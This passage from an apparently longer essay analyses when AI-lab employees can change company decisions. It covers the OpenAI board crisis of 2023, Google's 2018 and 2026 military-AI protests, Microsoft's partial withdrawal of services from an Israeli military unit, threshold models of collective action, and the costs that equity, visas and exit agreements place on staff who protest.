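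Rosie Campbell, a former member of one of OpenAI's safety teams, similarly told the jury that she had signed the letter only because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The total number of signatures doesn't distinguish people with her motive from those who admired Altman or wanted to sell shares.

### Microsoft, the investors and the silent board

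Fortune's analysis two days after the settlement credits the end of the crisis to the combination of OpenAI's potential loss of its staff and Microsoft's promise to hire all of them. The order of events supports this. Microsoft made its offer before the letter appeared, and the signatories based their threat on it. Without the offer, they could still have found other jobs, but they would have been threatening to scatter among a dozen employers, which is much less attractive to people who want to keep working together.

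Microsoft had less need for Altman to be reinstated. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that he would back Altman at either OpenAI or Microsoft. Shontell pointed out that OpenAI's collapse would still have hurt Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models to its own customers and might have owed OpenAI billions of dollars under their agreements. But Microsoft would have had OpenAI's people working for it. Nadella could therefore make refusing to reinstate Altman very damaging for the board, while demanding only changes to OpenAI's governance, as The Decoder reported.

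The investors wanted Altman back more urgently, because they could not move their investment to Microsoft with him. Some were considering legal action, and one told reporters on Monday that it might come the next day. Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, later recalled of the firing that "we just immediately went to war". Beltran relays a gentler account from OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, who spoke to Kushner around the clock that week and remembered him asking how the team was, not about his investment. Both accounts can be true, since an investor who hopes to recover a company has good reason to look after its staff.

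Shontell also said she understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft the staff letter, but she did not name the firm or say how she knew. This is plausible, given how closely investors and executives were working together, but one journalist's unsourced remark cannot establish it. If it is true, the letter was less spontaneous than it looked. That would not explain why 747 people signed it, and only the staff could have carried out the threat to resign.

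The directors made all of this easier by explaining so little. On legal advice, they said only that Altman had not been candid. Their private evidence, which the staff did not see before signing the letter, was far more detailed. Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He had been considering his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

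At the trial, Toner attributed the dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. If the directors had said this in November 2023 and shown some of the evidence, they might have divided the staff. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the reporter Keach Hagey, executives threatened to quit unless the board explained itself or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors did neither. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

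Better communication might still have failed. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, so she had seen the evidence, and she signed the letter anyway. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a summary of testimony and documents from the trial, describes her as privately supporting the board's decision while discussing a possible return with Altman. If neither she nor Sutskever would stand by the dismissal once the company seemed about to collapse, the memo alone would probably not have won over several hundred employees who had shares to sell.

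The formal inquiries did not settle how much the letter mattered. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", after which he regained his board seat. Its task was to examine the dismissal, so its conclusion does little to explain why the directors reversed it. OpenAI did not publish a full written report. During the negotiations, Altman had texted Nadella a plan for a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor handling the investigation. Sutskever testified, however, that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. The jury in Musk's case found in May 2026 that he had sued too late.

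### Was the letter decisive?

The board changed its decision, but the staff did not get everything they had asked for. One of the four directors kept his seat, and Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* described the result ten days later as "a barely modified status quo". That is a fair description of the executive posts but not of the board, because the nonprofit had lost most of the directors who were willing to overrule the chief executive.

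It is harder to judge whether the board would have given way without the staff. The board reportedly agreed in principle on the Saturday to resign, before there was any mass letter, which suggests that it might have. But senior researchers had already resigned and executives were threatening to follow, so even this early wavering was partly due to staff pressure. On Sunday night, the directors chose Shear even though Microsoft and the investors openly supported Altman. The main change on Monday was that nearly the whole company might leave and had somewhere to go. Toner has since said that the board had to choose between undoing the dismissal and watching the company fall apart. The investors had no votes to remove anyone, and a legal challenge would have taken much longer.

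The staff were therefore decisive in the sense that, without them, the board would probably have kept Altman out. Microsoft's offer to hire them was probably decisive in the same sense. Microsoft could not threaten the board with an exodus unless staff were willing to leave, and many fewer would have signed the letter if they'd had nowhere to go together.

The change has also lasted. Altman rejoined the board in less than four months and is still chief executive three years later. Investors disliked that a nonprofit board had been able to surprise them, and in 2024 OpenAI began planning to free its business from the nonprofit's control, though it later dropped that part of the plan.

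The remaining test is whether another company takes over the activity. A competitor's readiness to do so usually weakens a protest, but Microsoft's readiness strengthened this one because the staff wanted OpenAI's work to continue.

### When staff power works against restraint

OpenAI's founders gave the nonprofit board its powers so that it could overrule the company's commercial interests. When the directors first used those powers against the chief executive, the employees helped to defeat them. Staff power is therefore not a safeguard in itself, because employees who want their company to grow can use it to remove a restraint as easily as to impose one.

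The directors had dismissed Altman because they did not trust him. According to Toner, this was partly because he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The board had not tried to stop a model or slow down research, so it would go too far to say that the staff voted against safety. But a board that cannot dismiss its chief executive is unlikely to get him to hold back a valuable model, and OpenAI's next directors knew what had happened to their predecessors. Many of the company's safety staff left over the following years.

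The signatories, however, believed that the board was destroying both the company and the mission it was supposed to protect, and would not tell them why. In their view, if OpenAI collapsed, the same researchers would build the same systems at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could overrule anyone. Sutskever's testimony gives this argument extra weight because he had wanted Altman gone. He remembered executives telling the board that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replying that it would be consistent. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at that time was "definitely" no.

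Toner's position follows from the board's duty, and a director of an ordinary company could not have taken it. If an AI developer becomes dangerous enough, closing it may serve humanity better than keeping it open. But closing OpenAI in November 2023 would not have stopped the research, because Altman and his team would have continued it elsewhere. The directors could keep legal control of an organisation with hardly any staff, or they could bargain for an investigation and keep one of their seats. Even a director who cared nothing about profit therefore had reason to settle.

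The signatories' argument was somewhat circular, however. The research was likely to move to Microsoft mainly because they were threatening to take it there. Each employee could reasonably treat the departure of 700 others as a fact and sign to prevent it, as Campbell did, but together they created the danger they cited. If a few hundred of them had announced that they would stay and work under Shear, the board would have had a company to run and could have refused the letter's demands.

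The conditions that helped OpenAI's staff would mostly be missing if employees tried to stop the release of a dangerous model.

| Condition | OpenAI in November 2023 | A walkout to stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior managers | Signed the letter | Have probably approved the release |
| Investors | Wanted what the staff wanted | Want the revenue from the model |
| Employees' shares | Lose value if the staff fail | May lose value if the staff succeed |
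| Offers from other companies | Let the team continue its work elsewhere | May help a competitor to build a similar model |

By signing the letter in 2023, employees could defend the value of their shares, please their managers and, as many of them saw it, save the mission. An employee who objects to a release would probably have to give up the first two benefits. Far fewer people than the 747 who signed the letter could be willing to do that, even in a company where many privately share the objection.

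The demand in 2023 was also unusually easy for the company to meet. OpenAI's staff asked their board to reverse a three-day-old decision. The directors could do that with a few resignations and an announcement, while cancelling a finished model would be harder for any board.

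## Why did Google's staff win in 2018 and lose in 2026?

When Google's employees tried to stop the company from selling AI to the US military, they lacked the support from senior managers and investors that OpenAI's employees had in 2023. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested a single Pentagon contract, and Google let it lapse. In April 2026 more than 600 asked the company to refuse all classified military work, and Google signed an agreement for such work the same day.

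The staff were probably decisive in 2018, when Google could drop one small contract with little loss and the government did not punish it for doing so. By 2026, senior managers were committed to military customers, most rivals had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the government had retaliated against the one that refused. Fewer employees signed in 2026, but more signatures would probably not have been enough.

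### Project Maven and the protest of 2018

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The project's first task was to develop software to help them get through the footage (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). Google won a contract for part of this work in September 2017. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to conceal its role by working through another contractor, ECS Federal. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and had no offensive use. But the military wanted the analysis partly to aim its air strikes better, and Castelino (2018) warned in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that such software could lead to drones that strike without human control.

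The first resistance came from Google's cloud division. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that a group of engineers, whom colleagues called the Group of Nine, refused early that year to build an "air gap", which keeps a customer's data on machines physically separate from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military work.

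The refusal probably happened, since four current and former employees described it and Google declined to comment. Its effect is much less certain. One source said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, agreed to postpone the feature, while another said only that the group reduced its scope. The fuller text in Gulf Times adds that the air gap was not very difficult to build, so Google could easily have found other engineers to do it, and the nine had no veto. They mattered more as an example to colleagues, and Bloomberg's sources credit them with setting off the larger protest. At most they delayed Google's entry into this kind of work, because by 2026 the company was negotiating to run its AI on air-gapped military networks.

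Most employees outside the cloud division learned of Maven in February 2018, five months after Google won the contract, when questions about it spread on internal message boards. Gizmodo and The Intercept made it public in March. Employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 had signed by early April, and about 4,000 eventually did. In April, the head of the cloud business, Diane Greene, told a staff meeting that Google was drafting ethical principles (Fortune, 2018). Even so, about a dozen employees resigned, some because of the work itself and some because of how managers had treated their complaints, and more than 1,000 academics signed their own petition.

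Greene had also told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. On 31 May, The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) showed that her sales team expected much more. Engadget's *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018) quotes an email that put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months. The team thought this could grow to $250 million a year. Both amounts were small for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which took in about $137 billion in 2018. At that rate, it took in the equivalent of a year of the existing contract in about 40 minutes, and $250 million in about 16 hours.

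On 1 June, the day after the leak, Greene told cloud staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Six days later, Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to build weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance technology that violates international norms. But he said Google would keep working with armed forces in other ways.

### How much the staff won

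Google changed its decision, though by less than the staff had asked. They wanted Pichai to cancel the contract, but Google worked on it until it expired. The leaked emails show that Google had expected the work to grow, so it still gave up work it had planned on. ITPro Today's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* quotes Greene as saying that it had always been "an 18-month contract", which makes the ending sound more routine than it was.

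Greene's explanation is the best evidence that the protest caused Google's decision not to renew the contract. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) relays Gizmodo's report that she told staff Google would not choose to pursue Maven now, because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, likewise wrote that Google hoped to head off a rebellion. Greene's remark does not separate the staff's anger from the bad press. But much of that press was about the revolt, and the Pentagon and Google's sales team both wanted the work to continue, so Google would probably have renewed the contract if its staff had not protested.

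The victory began to erode before the contract ran out. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff that another company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. That July, The Intercept (2019) reported that employees were concerned Google was helping other firms supply AI to the Pentagon instead of signing such contracts itself.

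Google also dropped out of the contest for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, in 2018. Some accounts credit the staff or the new principles, but that is harder to establish, because Google lacked security authorisations that Amazon and Microsoft already had and might have lost anyway. Three years later it wanted a share of JEDI's successor. Fortune (2021) reported that Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, thought the 2018 protesters had caught Google's leaders "flat-footed" and suggested that the leaders were now better prepared. In December 2022 Google won part of the new contract, worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

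The written promise lasted until February 2025, when Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. In an interview recounted by Lovely, he denied that the change was a compromise he had made to keep pursuing advanced AI. He said nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted any more and that DeepMind needed to work with governments. Google now judges military uses by whether their benefits substantially outweigh their harms, which lets managers decide case by case.

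Maven continued after Palantir, a company that sells data analysis software to governments, took over the work, and the Pentagon has since made it a core system. Lovely notes that the Pentagon later used Maven to access Anthropic's models in classified settings. Employees held Google to its promise not to build weapons for more than six years, but those who wanted to keep AI out of drone warfare achieved much less.

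### The dismissals of 2024

Google's staff were divided for years over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI. Google said that Nimbus did not involve sensitive military work on weapons or intelligence, but its critics did not believe this.

On 16 April 2024, protesters staged sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California that lasted nearly ten hours. Google fired 28 employees within two days (Alba and Love, 2024) and about 20 more the following week. The Washington Post's *Google Fires More Workers After CEO Says Workplace Isn’t for Politics* (2024) gives a total of more than 50. That figure comes from the activist group that represented the workers, though Google confirmed that it had fired more people. The company's head of security accused the protesters of defacing property and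 physically blocking colleagues. Quartz quotes a memo in which Pichai told staff that Google "is a business" and not a place to disrupt co-workers or promote personal causes.

The firings show that managers no longer feared a wider revolt if they punished some of the protesters. They do not show that Google would have fired people for signing a petition, since many employers would dismiss staff who occupy an office. The sit-ins also withheld very little of the labour that Nimbus needed. Google had let the Maven contract lapse, but it could not do the same with Nimbus. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the terms prohibited both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular Israeli government bodies. Conceding would have meant breaking a contract with a government, and Google kept the contract.

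### Microsoft's partial withdrawal

Microsoft's staff had more success in 2025 over the company's services to Israel's military, with much help from journalists. On 6 August, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft opened a formal review nine days later. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. According to The Daily Star's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s use of spy tech*, no other American technology firm was known to have withdrawn services from Israel's armed forces during the war in Gaza.

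Employees and investors had been pressing Microsoft to end its ties with the Israeli military. Progressive International's *How Microsoft workers helped halt a major contract with the Israeli military* (2025) gives the workers part of the credit, but also quotes The Guardian's statement that Microsoft's decision "results directly from" the newspaper's investigation. The order of events supports The Guardian's account. In May, Microsoft (2025) published a statement on its services in Israel and Gaza, but it began the formal review only after the newspaper's report appeared.

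In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith also thanked The Guardian for its reporting. He explained that the newspaper had outside sources with information Microsoft could not obtain, because the company had promised not to look at its customers' data. Employees could not have supplied that information without breaking the same promise, so the reporting probably determined which services Microsoft cut off and when. Staff pressure may have made the findings harder to ignore. Smith had discussed the matter at a staff meeting, and he began his memo by acknowledging that many employees cared about it. Those facts are consistent with staff influence but are far from showing that it was decisive.

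Microsoft's terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it could act against Unit 8200 without adopting a new policy or giving up its other Israeli business. Smith stressed that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. The surveillance probably continued as well. According to *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, a Guardian report reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appeared to have moved its data within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

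Microsoft's critics had evidence that a customer was breaking one of the company's own rules. Google's staff would find it much harder to get such evidence in a dispute over classified work. Google had removed its most relevant rule in February 2025, and neither employees nor journalists can easily observe what happens on a secret military network.

### The campaign and letter of 2026

The 2026 dispute began in February, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and accept "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply chain risk, a label that threatened its business with military contractors. Many Google employees feared that their company would accept the terms Anthropic had rejected. Some signed a public letter with OpenAI staff that month, and about 250 in DeepMind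 and Google's research division petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any such deal.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, organised the petition to Dean. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) explains why he did not try to organise a mass walkout. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but that losing ten people it could hardly replace might change Pichai's mind. Even a group of ten might fall apart once Google had paid a few of them to stay. He therefore concentrated on Dean, who helped to lead Google's Gemini models and had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner also had several senior colleagues ready to back Dean if he confronted Pichai.

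The plan had some effect. In March, Dean and other Google employees signed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the government. The New York Times then reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials remembered the Maven protest and were reluctant to rely on Google, and that the brief added to their worry that the company might pull out again. OpenAI announced its agreement in late February, and Google signed two months later. The staff may have caused part of that delay.

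Turner made less progress inside the company. He wrote a 25-page proposal for binding limits and an internal review body. Hassabis sent it to two senior policy employees, but Turner never received their assessment. Senior managers assured him that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" agreement. Turner infers from the lack of binding limits in the contract that Dean probably never threatened to resign, because he would have expected such a threat to produce at least one. He declined to reveal what Dean told him in private.

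The better-known letter came on 27 April. More than 600 employees from DeepMind, the cloud division and other parts of Google signed it, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported that they included over 20 directors and vice presidents. They asked Pichai to reject all classified work. They argued that Google could not see how the military used its AI on a network cut off from the internet, so it would have to trust the military to respect any limits they negotiated.

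Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Pentagon may now use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides wrote that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto a use. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer, told Nolan (2026) for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google must also remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. He said OpenAI's agreement appeared to be stricter on surveillance and to lack that obligation.

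Walker, by then Alphabet's president of global affairs, answered the protest in a memo the next day. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments" since its earliest days, according to the Financial Times article *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. Employees who opposed the agreement then began asking for more transparency and oversight.

The letter fails the first test of a decisive action, since Google did exactly what the signatories had asked it not to do. The decision did not change, so there is no effect to attribute to the letter or to test for durability. Managers could hardly have considered the letter before signing the deal, so the outcome is weak evidence of how they would have responded to the same letter in February. Walker presented the non-binding sentence on surveillance and weapons as the approach of the other major labs, which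 suggests it was not a concession to staff. A refusal by Google would not have kept AI off classified networks, because OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply it. Turner accepts that xAI would have gone ahead regardless, but he thinks a refusal from a company of Google's size could have encouraged others to resist.

Several employees resigned after the signing. Turner left, as did a director whose departure Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the agreement. She formally resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left the same month over similar concerns, as 王 (2026) reported in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, which relays BBC interviews.

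Dean left in August, on the day Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, even though Pichai had tried to keep him. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) places both changes in a wider crisis at DeepMind. Turner acknowledges that no public information links Dean's exit to the Pentagon agreement. If Dean had threatened in April to leave over the contract, he might have won a concession. By August Google had signed, and nobody has reported that he offered to stay in return for changes.

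Staff gained one small concession. In November a Google executive told British employees that the company would not enforce its non-disparagement clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Breese connects this with Liguori, who had spoken publicly despite the clause. The concession makes future protest a little safer but does not change the military agreement.

### What had changed in eight years

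The two disputes differed in nearly every condition that affects bargaining power.

| Factor | 2018 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract value | $15 million over 18 months, with hopes of $250 million a year | Extension of a $200 million contract, in a much larger market |
| Share of staff signing | About 5 per cent | Less than 1 per cent |
| Job market | Strong for technology workers | Weaker for most engineers, very strong for leading AI researchers |
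| Readiness to fire | Wide tolerance of internal dissent | About 50 dismissals two years earlier |
| Government pressure | No known penalty for refusing | Retaliation against Anthropic, and a July deadline for other AI suppliers |
| Rivals' conduct | Amazon and Microsoft had similar contracts | OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, while Anthropic had refused |
| Management's position | Eager for government contracts, but with no settled policy on military AI | Publicly committed to military work |

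The business that might follow a military contract had grown by 2026. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group for the 2027 financial year, and a company that refused classified work could expect to miss much of that spending. The price of the contract itself explains little, since the whole $200 million agreement that Google extended in 2026 was worth less than the sales team had once hoped to earn from Maven in a single year.

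Fewer employees signed than in 2018, even though Google had grown, but support probably fell less than the number of signatures did. About 1,000 people had signed by early May. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan, the reporter, that many colleagues did not know about the agreement because Google had never clearly announced it. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said that Google had learned from that protest and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2018 employees had used such channels to learn about the contract and find one another. Fear also held people back, and a third of those who signed in April asked to remain anonymous.

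Laura Nolan also blames layoffs and the prospect that AI will replace engineers. This explanation is convincing for the thousands of ordinary software engineers who made up much of the workforce in 2018, but less so for DeepMind's best researchers, whose skills rival labs badly wanted. Turner says that OpenAI's safety team approached him when he left and that he turned it down. The employees most valuable to other companies could still have threatened to leave, but in 2026 too few of them did so before Google signed. About a dozen people had already resigned over Maven when Greene announced her decision, whereas most of the known resignations in 2026 came after Google had signed.

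Government pressure gave managers a much stronger reason to refuse the staff's demand. They had seen what happened to Anthropic, and Google had far more government business to lose. It also needed the administration's goodwill in its antitrust cases. Rivals' conduct made it easier for Google to sign, because a researcher who objected to military work could not avoid it by moving to OpenAI or xAI, and Walker could describe the terms as normal for the industry.

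These pressures do not fully explain what Google signed. Anthropic refused and challenged the government in court, where a judge called its treatment "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Turner. After staff protested and customers boycotted OpenAI, Altman apologised for its Pentagon deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google also had more than two months before the July deadline, which its managers could have used to seek binding limits, if only to find out whether the Pentagon would accept them.

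Google's managers seem not to have wanted such limits enough to risk the agreement. Greene had also wanted military customers in 2018, but the protest surprised her while Google was still working out its policy, and the company could retreat without abandoning a public commitment. By April 2026 managers had spent years winning back the Pentagon's trust and had removed the written promise that stood in their way. They still had some limits. The Next Web relayed a report that in February, after an internal ethics review, Google had left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms. Managers apparently distinguished between building a particular weapon and selling a general model that the military might use in one. Earlier protests may have helped preserve that distinction, though no public evidence shows that they did.

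The staff's victory in 2018 may also have made a second one harder. Pentagon officials were wary of Google because its staff had once forced it to abandon a contract. If Pichai had given way again in 2026, he would have confirmed their doubts and put Google's other military business at risk, which would have cost the company far more than the contract.

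## Why do employees who share a worry rarely act on it together?

Fewer than 1% of Google employees signed the April 2026 letter against classified military work. Some employees who stay out of such protests disagree with them. Others agree, but joining would hurt them personally, and they are willing to join only once many colleagues have. A company can therefore have many worried employees and very little protest.

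### A shared benefit and a private cost

The economist Mancur Olson described the basic difficulty in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a benefit for all its members, those who did nothing share in it, so each member does best by leaving the effort to others. If everyone reasons this way, nobody acts, even though all would gain if everyone did.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 employees would each value a policy change at $20,000. Each person who joins a protest raises the chance of the change by 0.1 percentage points and runs risks worth $1,000. The average gain to that person from joining is $20 (0.001 × $20,000), far less than the $1,000 risk, so a self-interested employee stays out. Yet if all 1,000 joined, the change would be certain and each would come out $19,000 ahead.

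Olson thought that small groups act together more easily, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and the others notice who is missing. Large groups need selective incentives, his term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person takes part. A union, for example, might offer cheap insurance only to its members. At OpenAI in 2023, the incentive was social pressure, as colleagues called and messaged people who had not yet signed the staff letter.

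Olson's theory fits a dispute over pay better than one over catastrophic risk, because employees who want safer AI want it largely for other people's sake. An employee with a one in a thousand chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people would save a thousand lives on average by acting, and many people would risk their jobs for that. Olson argued that even a selfless member of a large group would do nothing, since one person's contribution makes no perceptible difference, but his argument is unconvincing when enough is at stake.

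An employee's chance of changing a company's decision depends on how many others have already joined. The first person to sign a letter has almost no chance and is much easier to punish than the five-hundredth, who joins a protest that managers already have to take seriously. Even selfless employees may therefore wait for one another.

### Participation thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter developed a theory of how people wait for others before acting. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person joins in. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks in that person's view.

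Granovetter imagines a hundred people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in a third, and eventually all hundred are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is prepared to be second, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

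The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of people who have joined by a given moment, and F gives the share whose thresholds are at or below that level. Participation grows until the two shares are equal. Granovetter also considers a hundred people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Only about four of them act if the standard deviation (how widely the thresholds vary) is 12, but all hundred act if it is 13. The wider spread gives a few more people low thresholds, and their joining leads the rest to join. A workforce with some very determined objectors may therefore protest when a more evenly worried one does not.

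Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". The small number of signatures at Google therefore does not show that the other 99 per cent of employees approved of the military agreement.

The model is a limited guide to AI companies. Granovetter does not explain why people have the thresholds they do, and nobody appears to have measured them at a frontier lab. The simplest version also assumes that everyone can see how many others have joined, as people in a crowd can, but employees often cannot see this when they sit in different buildings and discuss a petition in private chats.

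### Lists, anonymous names and executives

Organisers can use the model to decide how to circulate a letter. If they publish it with one name, they depend on someone being willing to sign second. If they first approach likely supporters in private and publish it with fifty names, everyone with a threshold of fifty or less can sign at once. A conditional pledge, which binds people only when enough others have made it, is a more formal way to recruit people who won't act until others do.

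Secrecy makes collective action harder. In *Weaving Privacy and Power*, Kapoor, Sun and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 people who had organised collective action at American technology workplaces without a union. Retaliation by the employer, conflict with fellow workers, burnout and leaks to management were among the most common risks they had experienced. To protect themselves from managers, the organisers used tools the company did not own and limited who could see their plans. These precautions also hid a campaign's level of support from other colleagues, which could keep out people who would join only if many others already had.

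Anonymous signatures involve a similar trade-off. They make signing less risky, so more people sign early, but each signature probably does less to encourage the next person, because readers can't tell whether it came from a respected colleague or someone on their own team. A manager may also doubt that people who hide their names would resign. The anonymous third of the Google signatories in April 2026 raised the total but probably made the threat of resignations less credible.

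An executive's signature can carry much more weight than a junior employee's. Junior staff may reasonably expect that their boss will not punish them for signing a letter the boss has signed too. At OpenAI, the signatures of Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever also showed that the board had lost the people it needed to run the company. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the Google letter, yet it drew far fewer signatures than the OpenAI letter. Senior signatories seem to reassure others mainly when they include somebody with power over the decision or over the careers of those who sign.

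### What an employee can lose

Lab employees usually receive part of their pay as shares that vest (become theirs to keep) in instalments over several years. Someone who leaves gives up any shares that haven't vested. If OpenAI's standard $2 million package of 2023 vested evenly over its four years, a person who resigned after one year lost $1.5 million at the original share price, or $4.5 million if the shares had tripled in value. The sums may well be larger now, given what labs pay.

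A stock market listing can make leaving either harder or easier. Before the listing, staff can usually sell shares only when the company arranges or permits a sale, so anyone who quits in protest may be left with shares they cannot sell. OpenAI's employees are still in this position, and the prospect of a listing gives them a reason to avoid trouble until it happens. Companies often bar staff from selling for some months after the listing too. Once that period ends, people can sell their vested shares and live on the proceeds. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 may therefore free some of its longest-serving employees to take risks, although unvested shares will still give them a reason to stay.

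Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, partly links the weakness of technology unions to stock pay. About 3.7 per cent of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10 per cent of other workers. These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to stock pay rather than to high salaries or how easily programmers could once find another job.

For staff on work visas, losing a job can also mean leaving the country. The H-1B visa, which many foreign technology workers in the United States hold, depends on a sponsoring employer. A worker who loses the job normally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Tech Labor*, note that this dependence makes it harder for such workers to change jobs or speak out. Granovetter similarly expected teachers without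 tenure to need more colleagues on strike before they joined. The deadline is much more frightening for a junior engineer with children at an American school than for a famous researcher, who could probably find a new sponsor within days.

Even employees who don't go as far as the Google protesters who occupied an office in 2024 face a realistic danger of being fired. OnLabor's *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power* recounts an earlier case in which Google fired three employees who had campaigned against its work for the US border agency. The national labour board stated that the company had "arguably violated" the law. Such a finding may help the fired employees, but it cannot return them to their colleagues while the campaign is under way.

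In *GBye From Zora*, an organiser describes being fired by Google after years of activism. Zora had organised on and off since Project Maven and had saved enough money not to need work immediately. But most colleagues did not have Zora's personal contact details, so the firing cut Zora off from the people involved in the campaign.

Employees who leave also lose access to the work. Outside the labs, a researcher usually cannot study an unreleased model or run experiments on tens of thousands of chips. Safety researchers who resign over concerns about a system give up the chance to examine it, and they may never again work on anything so advanced.

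Researchers whose absence would delay the next model have the most bargaining power. Managers are least likely to dismiss them, so they have less need for safety in numbers. They also tend to hold the most stock, so they have more money to lose. Ordinary engineers need the protection of a group much more, but a company loses less when one of them leaves.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

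A non-disparagement clause forbids people to criticise a company, even if what they say is true and reveals no secret. If the clause continues after employment ends, resigning does not free them to explain why they left.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose the promise itself. Those who refused could lose their vested shares, which people normally keep when they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had refused to sign when he resigned that spring and was prepared to give up equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

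Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and it released most of those employees from the promise not to criticise the company.

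OpenAI gave way quickly, without anyone having to threaten a strike, because the demand was easy to meet. Dropping the clause delayed no model and cost almost no revenue, whereas keeping it would have angered current staff and put off applicants.

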